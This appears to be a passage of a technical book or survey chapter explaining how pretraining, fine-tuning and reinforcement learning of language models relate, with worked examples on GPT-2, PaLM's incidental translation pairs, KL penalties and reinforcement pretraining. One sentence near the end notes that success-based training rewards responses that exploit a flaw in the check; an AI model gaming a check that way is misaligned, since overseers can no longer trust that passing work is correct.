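### The first GPT as a semi-supervised method

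The first GPT combined pretraining with labels. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then added an output layer and trained the network further on labelled data for one task at a time, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They called the first stage unsupervised, the second supervised and the whole method "semi-supervised". The two stages maximise these sums:

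Pretraining: Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

Fine-tuning: Σ log P(label | input tokens)

The two sums differ only in the source of their targets, which come from the books in pretraining and from annotators in fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues also computed the first sum on the labelled texts and added half of it to the second. They found that this improved results on new data and sped up training.

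The method set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. On a dataset with only 2,490 examples, it reached 56 percent accuracy, below the 61.7 percent of an earlier network trained on several tasks at once. The paper describes unsupervised pretraining as a special case of semi-supervised learning, in which the unlabelled data provide a good starting point for the supervised stage.

### Writing a task as text

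Researchers had a well-known reason to doubt that modelling P(x) would help much with particular tasks. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) had observed in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* that density modelling brought disappointing gains, and argued that this was because its objective does not depend on the supervised task.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made the task part of the text in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. A system that can do many tasks has to model P(output | input, task), and all three can be written in words. A translation example becomes one sequence made up of an instruction to translate into French, an English text and its French version. The supervised loss is then the ordinary next-token loss, counted only on the French tokens. Radford and colleagues conclude that the global minimum of the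 unsupervised loss is also a global minimum of the supervised one.

This holds because the total loss is a sum with one term for each token. An unlimited model can set each conditional distribution separately, and the expected loss on a token is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Predicting "fromage" less accurately therefore wouldn't help such a model predict "cheese" more accurately. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can translate perfectly without modeling how often lines begin with "cheese".

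A model has a fixed number of parameters and a finite amount of training, so improving one prediction can make another worse. The translation accounts for only 0.32 of the line's 7.97 bits, or 4 percent. A second model that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 7.64 bits, so it models the line better even though it translates worse. Raising the probability of "cheese" from 0.01 to 0.0125 would reduce the first model's loss as much as making its translation perfect. Vapnik warned about this problem, which is more severe in a real corpus, where most documents contain no translations.

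Radford and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In preliminary experiments on tasks written as text, large enough language models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. GPT-2 was also far from the global minimum, since its loss on new text was still falling when training stopped.

The argument also assumes that the corpus and the task have the same correct answers. If a fifth of the web pages that translate a word get it wrong, a perfect model of the web gives the wrong translations a probability of 0.2. A different model would minimize the loss on a professional translator's dataset.

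### GPT-2 without further training

To collect varied examples of tasks, Radford and colleagues gathered the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted, each with at least three net upvotes. After cleaning, about 8 million documents remained. They then tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without any further training, and indicated each task only through the text they gave the model to continue. The scores below are out of 100 and measure overlap with reference answers, except on the factual questions.

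| Task | Text given to the model | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Document, conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news | Article followed by "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| English to French | Pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" | 5 | Slightly more for word-by-word substitution |
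| French to English | Example pairs of sentences | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translation pairs |
| Factual questions | Example questions with answers | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that search documents |

These scores are now of historical interest, and even in 2019 Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot performance far from usable. Their results still showed that a model trained only to continue text could start to do several tasks. Removing the hint "TL;DR:" lowered the summarisation score by 6.4 points, so the model was using the hint to identify the task. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest.

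The translation results surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages from the corpus. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, about 500 times less than is typical in research on translation without paired texts. Some of the French appeared alongside its English translation. In one article, for example, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Such a sentence is a labelled translation example, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

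### Thirty million translation pairs

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023) counted such examples in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They first used a program that identifies languages to find passages that mix English with one of 44 other languages. Within these passages, they turned each sentence into a vector and looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings.

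About 1.4 percent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 percent contained at least one translated sentence. PaLM's corpus has 780 billion tokens, so this share amounted to more than 30 million translation pairs. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only pairs with English and missed translations of single words and phrases. Briakou and colleagues also read 100 passages that the program had marked as mixing English and French. A fifth contained translations, and another fifth had related content in both languages, such as a summary. Most of the rest contained unrelated texts on one page, names or references in the original language, or people switching between languages.

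The pairs were good enough to train a conventional supervised translator. A translator trained on 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's data scored 37.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard labelled dataset.

Web authors often put a label such as "French:" before the translation in a pair, and researchers usually prompt language models to translate in the same way. Other authors write the language's name in the language itself, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues prompted PaLM with the second kind of label instead of the first, its average score for translating out of English rose from 31 to 45 on a measure that compares sequences of characters. The score rose mainly because PaLM wrote in the requested language 97 percent of the time, up from 69 percent. When the prompt also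 contained five example translations, the choice of label made no difference.

To measure how much the pairs contribute, the researchers trained smaller models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They replaced the removed passages with other text so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with and without five examples in the prompt.

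| Training data | 1 billion, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Translations made up only 0.5 percent of the training examples, but without them the smaller model lost more than half of the score it achieved when given no examples. The larger model lost only two or three points. After the researchers removed all the non-English text they could detect, the larger model still scored 17.3 when translating from these four languages with no examples. Accidental labels therefore explain much of the smaller model's ability but much less of the larger one's. However, the filters let some non-English text through, and a larger model may be better at learning from the little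 that remains, and nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size.

Whether these pairs count as labels depends, as with CLIP's captions, on whether the item is a single sentence or the whole web page. A corpus can therefore be "unlabelled", in that its collectors added no labels, and still contain millions of labelled examples.

### Adding tasks on purpose

Developers now also add such examples deliberately. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write questions or tasks, with answers, about a given text. They applied it to 40 million of the 200 million texts in their corpus and added the 200 million pairs it produced. The language models pretrained on this corpus learned, as usual, to predict every token, including those in the questions. The average score on nine tests rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters, and from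 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion.

Cheng and colleagues subtitled their paper *Language Models are Supervised Multitask Learners*, reversing the title of the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. But they used the same loss as the GPT-2 paper and changed only the training text.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and trained models from scratch on only instructions and answers. They collected about 18 million questions and requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and replaced the specific details with blanks. For example, a request to compare two particular things becomes a template for comparing any two. Their program matched each document with suitable templates and used the document to fill the blanks and supply the answer. Another model then graded the pairs and discarded the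 weak ones. This produced more than a billion pairs.

In the main comparison, Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. On a set of mostly factual questions, the model trained on instruction pairs scored 33.0 percent, against 24.0 percent for the one trained on the original documents. Models trained on three other kinds of synthetic data scored at most 27.1 percent. On open-ended requests, a judge model picked the instruction-trained model's answers over those of the model trained on the original documents 64 percent of the time.

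Some of this advantage probably comes from the format. The tests consist of questions and instructions, and the conventional model had not had the fine-tuning that normally teaches a model to respond to them. The comparison with the other synthetic datasets is fairer, since those also include questions with answers or rewritten documents. Patel and colleagues concede that standard pretraining would probably do better on perplexity, which is expected because their model learned the distribution of question–answer pairs, not of web pages.

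*FineInstructions* describes its method as "supervised" pretraining. In ordinary supervised learning, the input is the raw item and someone adds the answer. In *FineInstructions*, at least 80 percent of each answer comes directly from the document, and the question is added using a template based on what users ask. The data contain pairs of inputs and targets, but the targets are mostly parts of the original item, as in self-supervised learning.

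### What a base model is

These practices make it less clear what a base model is. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a base model in the usual way, as one that has only been through pretraining and continues text instead of following instructions. Given a question, such a model may well add more questions, as if continuing a list. A model pretrained on a billion instructions with answers has also only been through pretraining, but it follows instructions.

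Many developers also add a stage called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final training on a target dataset. The data for this phase are more specialised than ordinary web text and often include instructions with responses. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers of leading coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 use hundreds of billions of tokens in this stage. Much of this text consists of records of agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Ordinary pretraining data contain very few such records.

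The two most recent definitions differ on whether midtraining is part of pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes midtraining as a step developers apply to a finished base model. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) counts it as part of pretraining, so a midtrained model is still a base model. It also describes the midtraining data as unlabelled, although in other accounts the data often contain instructions with responses.

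A base model that answers questions well may have learned to do so from ordinary web pages, synthetic question–answer pairs or midtraining. Anyone who measures the effect of fine-tuning by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version needs to know what data the base model was trained on.

### Compression and the value of P(x)

The GPT-2 argument applies only to tasks that appear in the corpus. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of both GPT papers, presented a more general argument at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He began with the guarantee that supervised learning provides. If the training and test data have the same distribution, and the model has few parameters compared with the number of training examples, low training error implies low test error.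 Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because researchers minimise one loss but care about another.

Sutskever and colleagues had proposed a partial solution in 2015, which was to look for a function whose outputs have the same distribution as the labels. A function that turns English sentences into sentences with the same distribution as real French ones may well be close to a translator, even though nobody has paired any English sentences with French ones. This helps little with the mailbox, because any function that marks 30 percent of the emails as spam matches the distribution of labels.

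The 2023 argument is about compression. Arithmetic coding gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so the compressed text takes about as many bits as the model's total loss. A better model of P(x) therefore compresses text better. In the example, "cheese = fromage" would need about 8 bits, compared with 128 bits as 16 ordinary characters.

Let X now be a whole unlabelled dataset and Y a labelled one. Suppose a program compresses X to 1,000,000 bits, Y to 10,000 bits, and the two together to 1,004,000 bits. Compressing them together saves 6,000 bits because X and Y share patterns, and would save nothing if X were random noise.

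To define the most that X could possibly help, Sutskever used Kolmogorov complexity. K(Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y, and K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest one that does so when it can also read X. In slides on the talk, Kim (2024), in *An Observation on Generalization*, gives this bound for any compressor C that a computer can run:

K(Y|X) ≤ |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + O(1).

Here |C(Y|X)| is the size of Y after C compresses it using X, K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the data. The bound holds because a program containing C and the compressed file can output Y, and the shortest program that does so can't be longer than that.

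The ideal compressor's output is therefore longer than any other compressor's by at most about the length of that other compressor's program. Sutskever calls this excess "regret". An algorithm with low regret gets nearly all the help that X can offer, but X may offer none, so the argument doesn't contradict the example of the two mailboxes with the same P(x).

A neural network can't take an entire dataset as an input, so Sutskever replaced K(Y|X) with the joint complexity, using a standard result:

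K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log K(X, Y)).

Apart from a logarithmic term, the length of the shortest program for datasets X and Y together is the length of the shortest program for X plus K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program for Y given X. Compressing the two datasets together is therefore enough. Training a network on both by maximum likelihood approximates this, since the loss is the length of the compressed data, though the full length also includes a description of the network. Kim's *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a note from December 2025, calls K(Y|X) an unnecessary step, because a learner who prefers short programs should look for the shortest one for X and Y from the start.

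### Evidence from images

The success of language models is only weak evidence for this theory. Kim points out that these models predict the next token in both X and Y, so practice on X should help with Y whether or not the theory is true. Images provide a better test because, as OpenAI's *Image GPT* observes, text often contains questions with answers, but pixels don't clearly include labels.

Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, trained networks like GPT-2 to predict the pixels of small images one at a time, from top left to bottom right. They then froze each network and used labeled images to train a linear classifier on its internal features. The classifier's accuracy rose as the network's loss on new images fell during pretraining. The method reached 96.3 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A comparable network trained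 on ImageNet's labels reached 94 percent.

This supports the idea that learning P(x) can produce features useful for P(y|x), but the quality of the features depended on more than how well the network compressed the images. At the same loss, larger networks had better features. The best features were in the middle layers, and using the last layer, which is closest to the prediction of pixels, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points.

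Modelling P(x) was also less effective for learning image features than contrastive learning. On ImageNet, the largest pixel-predicting network reached 72.0 percent accuracy with 6.8 billion parameters, while SimCLR, a contrastive method that never estimates P(x), reached 76.5 percent with 375 million. OpenAI estimates that one of its pixel-predicting networks needed about 2,500 days of computation on a single graphics chip, compared with about 70 for a contrastive network with similar results.

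### From the ideal compressor to a real network

Even if the mathematics is right, a real network may be far from the ideal compressor. No program can compute K for every dataset, and as Kim notes, the theory does not account for how long a program takes to run. Applying the theory to networks means assuming that ordinary training is a good way to search for short programs. The evidence for this is mostly that networks work well on new data.

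A member of Sutskever's audience objected that the order of the data makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity but does affect how a network learns, according to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* Most developers train on X first and then on Y, so they aren't compressing the two together. Kim regards fine-tuning as a crude substitute for joint compression.

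The logarithmic term is small compared with a corpus but may be large compared with a set of labels. If K(X, Y) is 10¹² bits, its logarithm is about 40, so the equation allows an error of some unknown multiple of 40 bits. The spam labels of 100 emails take up at most 100 bits, so the equation guarantees almost nothing for a task with so few labels.

The labels may also be only a small part of Y, which includes the inputs. Kim therefore treats the inputs as given and counts only the bits needed for the labels. But training a network to compress everything gives every bit equal weight, and in "cheese = fromage" 96 percent of the bits have nothing to do with translation. This may be one reason a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. For coding agents, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that a base model's loss per byte of text did not reliably predict how well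 it performed after fine-tuning.

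## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

A base model continues text, but most users want answers to their questions, so developers train it further. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen pairs of prompts and responses. Then they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The formulas for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have a lot in common, although the names make them sound like three different kinds of learning.

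### The pretraining loss on fewer tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the prompt and the response as one text and gives every token a probability, as in pretraining. But the loss counts only the response:

loss = average of −log P(response | prompt).

In the earlier example, "cheese = fromage", the prompt is "cheese =" and the response is "fromage". The first model's pretraining loss is 7.97 bits, summed over all three tokens, while its fine-tuning loss is only the 0.32 bits for "fromage". The second model has a lower pretraining loss but a higher fine-tuning loss, 1 bit.

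Supervised fine-tuning changes the data and which tokens count toward the loss, but the loss on each token and the rule for updating the parameters stay the same. For this reason, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls ordinary next-token training "supervised pretraining" and treats fine-tuning as a continuation of it on a particular task.

The loss leaves out the prompt tokens, so training doesn't reward the model for estimating how often people ask about cheese. The model learns P(response | prompt), which has the same form as P(y|x), with a response of perhaps a thousand tokens in place of a label. It still learns to match the frequencies in the example responses, including the frequency of any mistakes.

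### A reward and a penalty

Reinforcement learning replaces the example response with a score. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human preferences in two stages. They first used ordinary supervised learning to train a reward model to predict which text a person would prefer. They then trained the language model to write text that gets a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

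Let P₀ be the starting model's probability for a response to a given prompt, and P the probability after training. Training maximises

J = Σ P(response) · reward(response) − β · Σ P(response) · log [P(response) / P₀(response)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from P₀, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

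One can find the best P without calculus. Define a target distribution

P\*(response) = P₀(response) · exp(reward(response)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = β · (log P\* − log P₀ + log Z).

When we put this into J, the P₀ terms cancel and leave

J = β · log Z − β · Σ P(response) · log [P(response) / P\*(response)].

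The first term doesn't depend on P. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of P from P\*, which is never negative and is zero only when P = P\*. The best model is therefore P\*.

Suppose a model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 54 in 70 percent of cases and 56 in the other 30 percent, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.70 and the right one 0.3 × e² = 2.22. Dividing by their sum, 2.92, raises the probability of 56 to 0.76. Always answering 56 would earn the full reward of 1, but the penalty would reduce J to 0.40, compared with 0.54 at the optimum. Other values of β give other optima:

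| β | Probability of answering 56 |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 |

### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that P\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with P₀ as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. The reward for 56 multiplies the odds of that answer by e², or about 7.4, much as the word "prize" multiplied the odds of spam by six in the first mailbox.

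The target is exactly a conditional distribution when the score only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If a chatbot must never curse, the target is P₀(response | no curse), in which cursing responses have probability zero and the others keep their relative proportions. One could also sample from this distribution without training, by drawing responses from P₀ until one contains no curse.

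Without the penalty, P₀ drops out of the objective, so there is no prior to update. Suppose someone asks for a name for a cat, and the base model suggests Tom with probability 0.2, Luna with probability 0.1 and something unusable with probability 0.7. Both names earn a reward of 1. Conditioning on that reward gives Tom 2/3 and Luna 1/3. But if the objective is the reward alone, any mixture of the two names is optimal, including always suggesting Luna. If Luna's reward rises to 1.01, always suggesting Luna becomes the only optimum. With the penalty included and β = 0.5, the extra 0.01 would raise Luna's odds against Tom by 2 percent.

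Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and say it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which models trained for reward became less fluent or more repetitive. They argue that a spread of answers is useful even for a question with one correct answer, such as 7 × 8, because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because combining several answers often works better than taking the single most likely one.

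Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximizing reward without a KL penalty causes collapse, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This is a good argument for keeping a penalty when variety matters. But the Bayesian view doesn't explain everything that happens in training. For example, they note that the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and they have no explanation for it.

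The penalty also has to be large enough to prevent collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to write code using their own confidence as the reward, and a penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. This fits the formula, in which a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at that β. A stronger penalty has a drawback, though. In a mathematical analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

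Developers can also limit the change by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as an implicit penalty and reports that an explicit one often adds little in practice. But it expresses doubt that the proof by Korbak and colleagues covers early stopping. If the proof does not, a model trained this way may resemble a conditioned base model without being one.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own successes

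Most methods of reinforcement learning for language models start from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the average reward fastest. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of the average reward is

Σ P(response) · reward(response) · gradient of log P(response).

One can estimate the gradient of expected reward by sampling responses from the model and averaging the reward times the gradient of log P(response | prompt). If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failures add nothing to the average. The estimate then points in the same direction as a supervised fine-tuning step on the successful responses.

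To check this on 7 × 8, suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering 56. At a probability of 0.3, the gradient of log P(56) is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In a typical sample of 100 answers, 30 are correct, so the estimate is 30 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.21. The exact gradient of the probability is also 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, so a success counts as 0.7 and a failure as −0.3. The failures now contribute to the gradient, but the expected total is still 30 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 70 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 21, or 0.21 per answer. Subtracting the average makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

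The two methods match only while the samples come from the current model. After the first update, the successful samples already collected come from an older version of the model. Reinforcement learning draws new samples, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps training on the old ones.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. Someone pulls them equally often and keeps only the successful pulls, so the data contain twice as many right pulls as left. A model fitted to these data pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 5/6 of its attempts, although always pulling right would succeed every time.

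This is conditioning again, because the model has learned P(lever | success). Collecting new data with this model and repeating the filtering and fine-tuning doubles the odds in favour of the right lever again, from 2:1 to 4:1, and after ten rounds in total they are 1,024:1. Repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning therefore approach the result of reinforcement learning without a penalty.

Qin and Springenberg also explain why a single round falls short. The average reward equals an average over the original data, with each outcome weighted by u, the ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's. Because u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing u with that expression gives a lower bound on the average reward. The only part of the bound that depends on the new model is the sum of log P over the successes, which supervised fine-tuning maximises. Earlier research on robots had used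 this bound.

| Probability of pulling right | Average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the original data) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 (fitted to the successes) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 1 (the best choice) | 1 | Minus infinity |

The bound is exact at the start and loosens as the model changes. It is infinitely loose for the best model, because that model gives zero probability to left pulls and the data include successful ones.

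Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to weight each example by how much more or less likely it has become under a recent copy of the model. After the first fit, left pulls have a weight of 2/3 and right pulls 4/3, so the weighted ratio of right to left pulls is 4 to 1, exactly as it would be in new data. They cap the weights, which can otherwise grow without limit on long texts.

They tested the method on a model with 32 billion parameters and 1,000 selected maths solutions. On AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 problems, the model scored 66.7 percent, against 56.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of three problems. Another language model had written the solutions, and its probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used those of their own starting model. The result therefore supports the weighting as a practical technique more than it tests the theory. In simulated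 robot tasks, their methods were competitive with standard reinforcement learning, though not always as good.

Other papers have found larger gaps. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on filtered data tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), leaving out failures keeps the model close to the source of the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers an explanation for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. For such tasks, a simple reward model is easy to learn from preference data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple reward model.

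Ordinary fine-tuning on someone else's responses can also be written as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) describes it as a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the probability the model gives the example. The division matters because a model that gives a response a probability of one in a billion would almost never produce it and earn the reward, whereas training on a single supervised example raises the response's log probability immediately.

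Developers therefore often use both methods. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate computers. It fine-tunes a base model on runs that have passed a check, collects more runs, and starts again from the same base model with the enlarged dataset. It then continues with reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of the results as the reward.

### Reinforcement learning on unlabelled text

Reinforcement learning has also moved into pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made predicting the next token a reasoning task. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes its reasoning and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to annotate the text, since the document contains the answer.

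A model that maximises this reward learns the most common continuation, whereas one that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss learns the distribution P(x). Suppose "fromage" follows "cheese =" in 80 percent of documents and "brie" in the rest. Predicting "fromage" with probability 0.8 and "brie" with probability 0.2 minimises the loss, but samples from these predictions match the document only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. Always predicting "fromage" matches 80 percent of the time and earns more reward.

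Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. A smaller model picked out tokens that were hard to predict, and the model being trained wrote eight attempts at each, with no KL penalty. The trained model predicted 45.1 percent of tokens correctly on the easiest of three test sets and 23.8 percent on the hardest. The starting model scored 41.6 and 20.4 percent when it predicted directly, but only 3.3 and 1.4 percent when it reasoned first. Most of the improvement in reasoning mode therefore only brought the model up to the starting model's accuracy at direct prediction.

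After further reinforcement learning on 256 questions with known answers, the model solved 58.3 percent of 200 test questions. The starting model solved 52.7 percent after the same final training. A version that first continued ordinary next-token training on the same maths texts solved 13.0 percent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and a model that could already reason.

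*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a similar method to predict whole segments of text, and calls the objective self-supervised. At NVIDIA, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, chose a reward closer to the pretraining loss:

reward = log P(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log P(next token | text so far).

The second term comes from a slightly older copy of the model, which does no reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.8 to 0.9, the reward is 0.12, and if it lowers the probability to 0.4, the reward is −0.69. The average reward is the amount by which reasoning reduces the cross-entropy loss. RLP therefore still rewards accurate probabilities. In the "fromage" example, reasoning that raises the predicted probability from the correct 0.8 to 0.9 has an average reward of −0.04. The same change would increase the average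 matching reward, because the share of matches would rise from 68 to 74 percent.

RLP updates the model only through the tokens of its reasoning and doesn't add the ordinary loss. The method could be applied to every token, but the experiments applied it to one random token per document. The table gives average percentage scores on maths and science tests. "Final training" means the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for every model.

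| Model | 1.7 billion parameters | After final training | 12 billion parameters | After final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3 | 39.3 | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 | – | – |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

For the larger model, RLP's lead shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 after the final training, so the usual later stages also provide much of what RLP added. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. In a separate comparison, ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much text to match RLP's computation and scored 38.0 percent, against 43.4 percent for RLP. RLP also scored higher than reinforcement pre-training with equal computation, by 42.9 to 35.7 percent.

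Adding a KL penalty lowered RLP's score from 42.2 to about 41.4 percent. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always need the penalty, at least when the tests measure correctness and not variety.

### The 2026 comparison with mixed fine-tuning

Some follow-up studies have had favourable results. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapted the idea to models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 81.8 to 85.4 percent in a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

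In the most careful test so far, *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) question the earlier results, arguing that those studies chose a weak baseline. Fine-tuning a reasoning model only on short solutions disrupts its tendency to write out its reasoning, which would explain the 13.0 percent. They instead mixed 421,000 short solutions with 152,000 long reasoning traces in a single stage of supervised fine-tuning. They then trained every model with the same reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

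| First stage of training | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Short solutions, then reasoning traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning on next tokens | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning on next sentences | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Short solutions and reasoning traces mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Reinforcement learning on the short solutions improved results by about five points over reasoning traces alone, but mixed fine-tuning helped more and took less than a sixtieth of the computing time. Adding reinforcement learning on next tokens or sentences after the mixed stage brought no further gain.

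Tang and colleagues also found that, with the next-token method, the model could already predict nearly half of the supposedly hard tokens without reasoning. During training, its reasoning shrank to a few short templates. When they changed the training to prevent this, the final results were slightly worse, so the templates weren't what limited the method's performance.

The study used one base model and mathematical text. Its next-token method used the matching reward of Dong and colleagues, so the results don't show whether RLP's reward would do better against the same baseline.

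### Leaving out the prompt

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to the marginal distribution. The model answers maths problems as usual and receives a score, but the update treats the response as if it had no prompt. It therefore changes P(y), the probability of the response, instead of P(y|x), its probability given the prompt.

This can work because a language model uses the same parameters for P(response) and P(response | prompt), whereas Seeger's argument about unlabelled data assumed separate and independent parameters for the two distributions. Tan and colleagues found that, for all 400 sampled responses, a small step to raise P(response) also raised P(response | prompt).

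The method kept up with ordinary reinforcement learning for about 150 steps and then collapsed. Raising the probability of correct responses without their prompts harmed the model, but lowering the probability of wrong ones helped at first. The researchers therefore began with a short phase that only lowered the probability of wrong responses, then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 57.5 percent accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 55.8 percent for the standard method and 57.0 percent for the best alternative. The gain is small. This P(response) also differs from the P(x) of pretraining, because the responses still come from a particular set of maths problems.

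### Whose outputs, and what the score measures

After these reformulations, the training methods still differ in two practical ways: whether the training text comes from the model or from elsewhere, and whether the score measures agreement with existing data or success at a task.

| | Agreement with data | Success at a task |
|---|---|---|
| Text from people or other models | Pretraining, fine-tuning on example responses | Fine-tuning on another model's checked solutions |
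| The model's own text | Reinforcement pre-training, RLP | Fine-tuning on its own checked solutions, reinforcement learning with checked answers |

The source of a model's training text limits what the model can learn. If a model trains on its own attempts and solves a problem once in a million tries, 1,000 samples have about a 0.1 percent chance of including a solution, and without a solution a 0/1 reward provides no signal. One solution from another source would be enough to start. But a model that learns only from text from other sources gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

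The score determines which behaviour is best. A model that perfectly matches its data repeats the errors in that data at the same rate. Training on a success score can produce a model that makes fewer errors, but it also rewards any response that passes the check, including one that exploits a flaw in the check.

A method's name often doesn't indicate where the training outputs came from or how they were selected. "Supervised fine-tuning" can mean training a model on human-written outputs, on another model's checked solutions, or on its own successful outputs, and all three use the same loss.

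## Adding labels to generative training, 2014 to 2026

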